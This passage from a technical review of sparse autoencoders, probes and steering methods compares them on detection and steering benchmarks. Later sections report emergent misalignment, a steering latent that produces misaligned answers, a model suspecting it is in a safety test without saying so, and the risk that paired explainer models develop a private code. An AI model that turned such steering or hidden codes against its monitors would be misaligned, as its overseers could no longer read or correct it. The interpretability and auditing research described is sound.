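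Comparing those relations takes more care, because each model has its own coordinates and the models may also differ in width. One approach is to pair latents that are active on the same text, then look for a rotation that maps one set of decoder directions onto the other. A rotation leaves every cosine unchanged, so if the match is perfect, any two latents in one model have the same cosine as their partners in the other.

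Two unrelated sets of directions can match closely up to a rotation. If 100 random directions in one 2,304-dimensional space are paired arbitrarily with 100 in another, the best rotation brings the pairs to an average cosine of about 0.99, because both sets are almost orthogonal. A useful test therefore has to compare the real pairing with shuffled ones. A match that passes may still come from the statistics of text, which produce the circle of months in simple word embeddings as well as in language models. It would then show that both models have learned the same patterns, but not that they compute in the same way. Using the same training method on both sides could also introduce the same distortions.

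*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison within a single model. The researchers grouped activation vectors for related concepts into clusters and did the same with the sparse codes. They then compared the two using Procrustes analysis, which shifts, scales and rotates one arrangement of points to fit another. A disparity of 0 means a perfect fit. In GPT-2, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, the disparity was 0.15 to 0.30 for weekdays, 0.40 to 0.61 for months and 0.53 to 0.63 for chemical elements.

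Encoding therefore seems to rearrange the concepts, though the numbers are hard to interpret. Sun, Wu and colleagues first reduced both sets to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which itself distorts distances. The weekdays also formed only six to nine clusters, and a few points are easier to align by rotation than many. The results concern the codes, so the reconstructed vectors may still keep their original arrangement.

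### Making dictionaries agree

Gerasimov and colleagues list methods that aim to make SAEs from different seeds agree more, by tying the directions to examples in the data, putting the latents in a fixed order, or training on text the model generated. They also measured stability in GPT-2 by training 96 TopK SAEs from different seeds. They call a latent stable if at least 95 percent of the other SAEs contain a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine of 0.7 or more with its own, and unstable if at most 5 percent do. About 52 percent of latents were stable and 10 percent unstable. An L1-trained SAE with similar sparsity had 81 percent stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but it explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for the TopK SAEs.

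Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8 percent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success pooling latents from many SAEs. They removed near-duplicates, built a new SAE from the latents that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

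Agreement alone is weak evidence that the latents are real. Starting every SAE from the same seed would produce perfect agreement, but that agreement would not be evidence about the model. Absorption could also be consistent across runs, since the training objective favors letting the latent for "short" take over part of the direction for S in every run.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer better evidence than agreement between training runs. They removed stable latents from the reconstruction, then separately removed four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable ones did far more harm to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. They also repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stability disappeared. Stability therefore distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which average label scores may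 not do. These results partly restore the argument that the latents that reappear belong to the model, but they don't support that argument for the rest.

### One space, several dictionaries

Dictionaries might also disagree because they describe the same structure in different ways. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish between methods that describe a shape by directions that span it and methods that place points along it. Neither the directions nor the points are unique, so two dictionaries could share no latents and still describe the same circle.

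Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial vectors in 32 dimensions. They spread the directions of 80 features through the whole space and confined those of another 20 to a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds nearly always found the 80 features. Latents for the plane reappeared only about 25 percent of the time, although the plane itself was the same in every run.

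In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one SAE span a subspace that closely matches the one spanned in other SAEs. But this subspace is large, with an effective dimension about 60 percent that of the whole space. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60 percent of the variance of any set of directions, so the agreement has to be well above 60 percent to mean much. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that all unstable latents arise in this way.

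Under this reply, the premises about reconstruction and labels still hold, but part of the conclusion has to be dropped. For the unstable latents, the subspace comes from the model, while the particular directions come from the SAE and its seed. Korznikov and colleagues object that researchers label, steer and remove latents one at a time, which makes sense only if single latents mean something. They also doubt that groups of latents do much better. When a classifier could use five latents instead of one, fully trained SAEs beat the best frozen baseline by only 3 to 8 percent. In five of the six comparisons, however, this margin was larger than the margin with one latent, so training may improve groups of latents more than the single-latent tests suggest.

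## Directions found with labels, and how sparse features compare

Neurons, random directions and principal components are easy baselines for an SAE to beat because nobody chose them with a particular concept in mind. Someone who already knows the concept can collect texts with and without it and compute a direction from the two sets. This needs no dictionary and very little computing power. If such directions work as well as latents or better on the same tasks, the reason to use an SAE has to be something that labels can't provide.

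### Ways to turn labels into a direction

The oldest method is the word-vector offset. Write e(w) for the vector of word w. From pairs such as man and woman or king and queen, one computes

v = average of e(woman) − e(man), e(queen) − e(king), …

This makes sense only if all the pairs differ by roughly the same vector and by nothing else. In the search for parallelograms, that assumption failed for countries and capitals because the words also differed in length.

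A **linear probe** learns a direction w and a bias b from labelled activation vectors, so that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

is close to 1 when the text contains the concept and close to 0 otherwise. It assumes that a flat boundary can separate the two groups. For a quantity such as a date, linear regression uses w·h + b itself as the prediction.

The **difference of means** needs no training:

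v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

Here h̄₊ is the average activation vector for texts with the concept, and h̄₋ is the average for texts without it. The method assumes that the two sets of texts differ only in the concept. If the texts about cats are also more cheerful, v will partly represent cheerfulness too.

Probes and differences of means can give different directions even with ideal data. Take "cat" = (1, 0) and "happy" = (0.6, 0.8) again, and suppose "happy" varies independently of "cat". The difference of means is a multiple of (1, 0), the model's vector for "cat". The best probe direction is a multiple of (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to "happy", so "happy" doesn't affect the probe's output. Scaling this direction to length 1 and adding it to an activation vector adds 1.25 times "cat" and subtracts 0.75 times "happy".

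A **steering vector** is any vector that one adds to the activations to change the output:

h̃ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. A difference of means can serve as v, or gradient descent can learn v directly by making a set of desired responses more likely. Both versions assume that the same push has much the same effect on every prompt, which was untrue of most latents whose effects Hoang and colleagues measured.

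### Output words and the causal inner product

A model also has a vector γ(y) for every output word y. It scores each word as λ·γ(y), where λ is the final activation vector after normalisation. The dot product of λ with γ("queen") − γ("king") is therefore the log-odds of "queen" against "king", which makes this difference a direction for gender.

Angles between such directions are less meaningful than they look. Take any invertible matrix A and any constant vector γ₀, and replace λ with A⁻ᵀλ and γ(y) with A(γ(y) − γ₀). The new score is

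λ·γ(y) − λ·γ₀

The second term is the same for every word, so the model's probabilities don't change, but the angles between directions do. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but after halving the first coordinate their cosine is −0.6. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

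Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a way to choose A before their work on hierarchies. They want concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, to be at right angles. The **causal inner product** of two output-word directions u and v is

uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the requirement as causal selectivity: moving along the direction for one concept should leave the probabilities for an unrelated concept unchanged.

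The new product relates the direction used to read a concept to the direction used to change it. If u is the output-word direction for gender, one reads gender with u and changes it by adding a multiple of Σ⁻¹u to λ. This changes the log-odds between two words that differ in language in proportion to vᵀΣ⁻¹u, where v is the difference between their output vectors. The change is zero if gender and language are orthogonal under the new product. The method assumes that pairs of output words can express the concept and that Σ captures which concepts vary independently. It fits most naturally in the last layer, where the scores are computed directly from the activation vector.

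### Truth, places and character traits

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, they found one that lets a simple probe make this distinction across different topics and datasets. This transfer matters because a probe trained on one topic could learn some other property that the true statements on that topic share. Marks and Tegmark also found that directions from differences of means influenced the model's answers more than directions from other probes, as the "cat" and "happy" example would suggest.

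In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Wes Gurnee and Tegmark used linear regression to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events from language-model activations. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) cites this as evidence for linear representations. As with the years in Karkada and colleagues' work, an accurate regression doesn't show that the model uses the coordinates or dates in its computation.

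**Persona vectors**, which Anthropic and its collaborators described in 2025, are directions for character traits, found by difference of means. The vector for sycophancy is the mean activation over answers that flatter the user minus the mean over answers that don't. Adding the vector to the model's activations can strengthen the trait, and taking its dot product with them can monitor it. Researchers have also linked refusals in chat models to a single direction.

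### Matching a labelled direction to a dictionary

One can check whether a dictionary contains a labelled direction by listing the latents whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity with it. For a probe, encoder vectors are a fairer comparison, because both are used to read information from activations. The highest cosine similarity needs to be well above chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.085.

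A sparse dictionary may represent a concept even when the labelled direction has a low cosine with every decoder direction. For example, if the labelled direction is an equal sum of ten orthogonal decoder directions, its cosine with each is 0.32. Feature splitting makes such cases likely. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents similar to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, and that picking only the latents with the top statistical scores is not the best strategy.

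Running the labelled direction through the SAE's encoder and reading off the active latents can give badly wrong results. The SAE learned from whole activation vectors. Taking a difference of means cancels everything the two sets have in common, so the resulting vector lies outside the encoder's training data.

Suppose a latent has a bias of −20 and a threshold of 10. Its dot product is 25 with the average vector for ordinary texts and 40 with the average for texts that contain the concept. Adding the bias gives pre-activations of 5 and 20, so the latent is off for the first and on for the second. But its dot product with the difference between the two averages is 15, which gives a pre-activation of −5, so the encoder leaves the latent off even though it distinguishes the two sets of texts. Multiplying the difference by a large number makes the bias negligible, but eventually switches on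 every latent with even a slightly positive dot product.

Strengths in a sparse code also can't be negative. If the labelled direction is "polite" minus "rude", two orthogonal directions of equal length, the code can include "polite" at strength 1 but not "rude" at strength −1. The reconstruction therefore misses half of the labelled direction's squared length, unless the dictionary has a latent pointing opposite to "rude".

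Both problems disappear if one encodes the individual activation vectors, averages the codes within each set and then subtracts:

v = W_dec(z̄₊ − z̄₋) + (ē₊ − ē₋)

Here z̄ is an average sparse code and ē is an average reconstruction error. The decoder's constant vector cancels, so the equation is exact. The differences in strength can be negative, and the last term is the part of v that the dictionary doesn't account for. The decomposition still depends on the SAE, which may have split or absorbed the relevant latents.

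### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well these methods detect a concept in text and steer a model to include it. The comparison used two layers from each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses.

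The score for detection is AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any scale gives 0. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on five instructions and tested it on another five. The averages over the four layers were:

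| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Learned steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains small additions to the model's weight matrices. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, a method that trains one direction for detection and steering together.

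Much of the SAEs' failure at detection came from the latents' automated labels, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge favour narrow, word-level concepts. Choosing the latent with labelled texts instead raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 with the same dictionary. Steering did not improve, so a latent that detects a concept well may still steer poorly. The gap is clearer for the linear probe, which matched the difference of means at detection but scored less than half as much at steering.

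The detection task may also be too easy to be a good test of representations. A classifier that used only the word counts of each text, not Gemma's activations, scored 0.914. For steering, the difference of means did better than the SAE on about 59 percent of concepts, a fairly small advantage, and both did much worse than prompting.

### 113 probing tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) focused on detection and used existing datasets instead of generated text. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline was on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Their main experiments used the last token's activation vector at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

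An SAE's code is computed from the activation vector, so it can't contain information about the concept that the vector lacks. It could still make the concept easier to learn from limited or faulty data. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tried small training sets, sets with very few positive or negative examples, wrong labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts. For each SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average strengths differed most between the two classes, then fitted a classifier to them.

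With 113 tasks, some SAE probes will outperform other methods by chance. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's existing methods would help. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test accuracy. Adding them didn't meaningfully improve results with scarce or unbalanced data either. For wrong labels and shifted texts, where validation results would be misleading, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse.

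One latent that detected mentions of a living room failed to transfer from English to French. Its AUROC was 0.99 in English but fell to 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Removing latents that looked irrelevant improved performance on two of the three shifted tasks the researchers examined, but the gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift.

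An earlier study at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. It pooled across tokens by taking the maximum of each latent, and of each coordinate of the activation vectors, over the whole text. Pooling helps latents more than raw coordinates, because there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to be meaningful. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 2.2 percent of tasks without pooling and on 19.6 percent with it. When the baseline also used a learned method of combining tokens, SAE probes won on 8.7 percent.

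These results are strong evidence against using SAEs as general-purpose detectors. They are weaker evidence about whether latents match the model's features because, as Kantamneni and colleagues note, even the true features might give a probe only a slight advantage.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) report in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority in response to such findings. In the team's own tests on detecting harmful intent, ordinary linear probes had also generalised better than probes on SAE latents. DeepMind kept working on SAEs and later released Gemma Scope 2.

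### Whether the benchmarks can rank SAEs

Researchers also compare SAEs with each other, often using *SAEBench*. Besides absorption, it covers sparse probing, automated labels and two tests that remove latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears after removing the latents most associated with the misleading cue. It is based on Marks and colleagues' repair of a gender-biased classifier. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether removing the latents for one class lowers the accuracy of that class's probe more than the accuracy of the other probes.

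In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each benchmark five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. TPP with 50 latents removed gave an average score of 0.094, and the scores from two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. He also scored new SAEs as they trained. With 500 latents removed, their SCR and TPP scores fell over the course of training, even though training should improve an SAE. On artificial vectors with known features, SCR with many latents removed gave higher scores to SAEs that had recovered the features less accurately.

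Chanin recommends dropping both tests, SCR and TPP. If a claim that one design is better at removing misleading cues is based on these scores, it therefore needs other evidence.

The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets instead of the original five. Even this had trouble telling similar SAEs apart. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures detected a difference between variants that was clearly larger than chance. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. Small improvements between SAE designs may therefore be noise, particularly when researchers train each design only once.

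### Choosing latents by what they do

One reply to AxBench is that it steered with the wrong latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that detect a pattern in the input from latents that promote particular words in the output. To find the second kind, they take the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most, judging from the weights alone as Liu and Deng did. They then boost the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and compute

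P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where r is the rank of the best-placed of those 20 tokens, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The **output score** is the rise in P that boosting the latent causes.

A latent at layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" had an output score near zero. Boosting it moderately did nothing useful, and boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school". A latent for hair at layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and boosting it by the right amount led the model to write a fluent sentence describing a girl with messy hair. Latents with high output scores were mostly in late layers and were rarely good detectors.

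For AxBench's concepts in Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 and got steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140. Their scores without the filter were already 0.293 and 0.387, so some of the gain over AxBench came from other differences in the procedure. The filter also removes concepts whose latents steer badly, while the results for LoRA and the difference of means cover all the concepts, so the comparison with those methods is uneven. The output score is still useful for choosing among several latents for the same concept.

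Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blame the labels more than the choice of latents. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They ranked the matches by how well the share of tokens on which a latent was active predicted the tag. After dropping rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept up to 50 of the best matches for each of 11 forums. Steering with these latents came close to AxBench's LoRA result on several forums, though it remained below prompting. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference.

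Part of this improvement must come from choosing easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen kept popular topics that already had a well-matched latent, while AxBench's LoRA score comes from a different list of concepts. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels. Jørgensen and Hansen cite tuning the strength separately for each latent as another difference from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues describe doing the same for each concept. The latents' scores for including the concept came close to those for prompting. This is stronger evidence than the improvement itself, and it suggests that the Stack Exchange labels describe what the latents do.

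The result of such a comparison can also depend on which SAE is used. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compares 15 dictionaries with a difference of means, at the same steering strength, in a model of astronomical data. All 15 beat a random direction, but only some beat the difference of means, and the variation between seeds was larger than the effect in question. AxBench and both replies used released Gemma Scope SAEs, so none of them measures this variation.

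*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the number and closeness of a decoder direction's neighbours partly predict how much steering the latent needs. The rank correlation was −0.55 at its strongest and weakened in deep layers, so these measures could help identify latents that are hard to steer with, but they can't replace testing.

### Concepts nobody named in advance

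Peng and colleagues accept most of the negative results but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. AxBench and the probing study start with a named concept and test how well a method detects or produces it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful when the goal is to find an unknown concept, as in "What concepts predict engagement on news headlines?" Researchers can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of, but an SAE gives them thousands of candidates to test against the number of clicks.

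Two examples from Kantamneni and colleagues fit this description. One dataset contained text by people and by ChatGPT, and a latent that responded mainly to full stops separated them with an AUROC of 0.82. The researchers then noticed that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, a flaw in the dataset unrelated to style. In another dataset, a latent for ungrammatical sentences conflicted with many of the labels, and those labels turned out to be wrong. A vote among three language models rejected about 25 percent of the labels in a sample. On the sentences whose labels were rejected, the latent was considerably more accurate than a classifier trained on the original labels.

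But logistic regression could find both flaws too. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran their human-or-ChatGPT classifier on other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The concept was unknown, but the labels for the outcome were enough to train an ordinary probe and inspect it. In such cases, the SAE has the advantage of separating the reasons for a prediction into several latents with ready-made descriptions, while the probe combines them in one direction.

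**Emergent misalignment** is a harder test of Peng and colleagues' position. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, behaves harmfully in unrelated conversations. OpenAI's researchers used an SAE to look for the internal change, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports several "misaligned persona" features. The feature for a toxic persona had the largest role. Boosting it made models more misaligned, and suppressing it made them less so. Its activity also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before tests of the models' answers had revealed a problem.

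As in the auditing game, the researchers knew something was wrong and used latents to look for the cause, which supports the claim about discovery. But they then used the feature they found for detection and steering, the two tasks on which SAEs had done badly in AxBench. A latent can evidently work well for a known concept if researchers choose it for its effect on the behaviour they care about.

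In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the method to four open-weight models. Harmful training strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened latents connected with safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with a single latent made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and brought misaligned models back to near their original rates of misaligned answers. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text connected with these latents, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

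Finding the cause may not have required an SAE. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a way to extract the relevant subspace before any misaligned model exists. It also cites work in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction, so an obvious alternative to an SAE is the difference of means between a model's activations before and after the harmful training. This would give one direction to monitor or remove, but no list of parts such as sarcasm and manipulation. Those parts led Vetter and colleagues to the stories in the training data.

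### Directions for what a model could say

An SAE looks for directions that rebuild activation vectors, whether or not the model uses them for anything interesting. Anthropic's **Jacobian lens** starts from the output instead. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which record how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. For a word w, the lens uses, roughly,

average over contexts of ∂(later score of w) / ∂h

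This is the direction in which a small change to the activation vector would most increase the model's tendency to say that word later. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a summary on a neuroscience blog, describes the results as the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize". The average takes the later layers into account, unlike Liu and Deng's weight-based scores.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the resulting set of representations the **J-space**. The model can report what is in the J-space, deliberately hold things there, and use them for steps of a problem that it doesn't write out. In Anthropic's example, once France is in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space,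 it still conversed normally but could no longer do more complex reasoning.

According to Anthropic, J-space patterns are smaller than other representations even though they affect such tasks. An SAE is trained to reduce reconstruction error, which depends more on large components, so it may miss small ones or spread them over several latents. The Jacobian lens also supplies a word with each direction, so the directions don't need to be labelled separately. But it is a poor tool for studying grammar and simple recall, which seem to happen mostly outside the J-space. Because the lens averages over contexts, it would also hide a direction that promotes different words in different contexts, as Hoang and colleagues' pointer-like latents do.

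### Explanations in sentences

Anthropic's other new method does without a dictionary altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One, the verbalizer V, turns an activation vector into a passage of text. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only the text and tries to recover the vector:

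text = V(h), ĥ = R(text)

Like an SAE, a **natural language autoencoder** (NLA) needs no labels and is judged by how well it reconstructs the original activation. It encodes the activation as an explanation in ordinary sentences instead of a sparse list of numbers. The smaller the difference between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ, the better the explanation is supposed to be. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the outputs of tools such as SAEs "don't speak for themselves".

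Sentences can express relations that a list of latents leaves out, such as that the model is counting forward from Monday. The explanations also indicated that Claude suspected it was in a safety test when it hadn't said so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a benchmark in which automated agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with NLAs did better than the baselines and could succeed without access to the model's training data. That access had been important to some teams in the earlier auditing game.

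An NLA can reconstruct an activation vector well even if some of the sentences it writes are false. Its two models learn together, so they could come to use certain phrases as a private code, with meanings a reader wouldn't guess. And because the verbalizer is a full language model, it could infer something from the vector that the original model never worked out, which is an extreme case of the worry about powerful encoders. An SAE latent has a fixed direction, which researchers can remove to see what changes. To test a sentence from an NLA in the same way, they first have to find the part of the activation vector it refers to.
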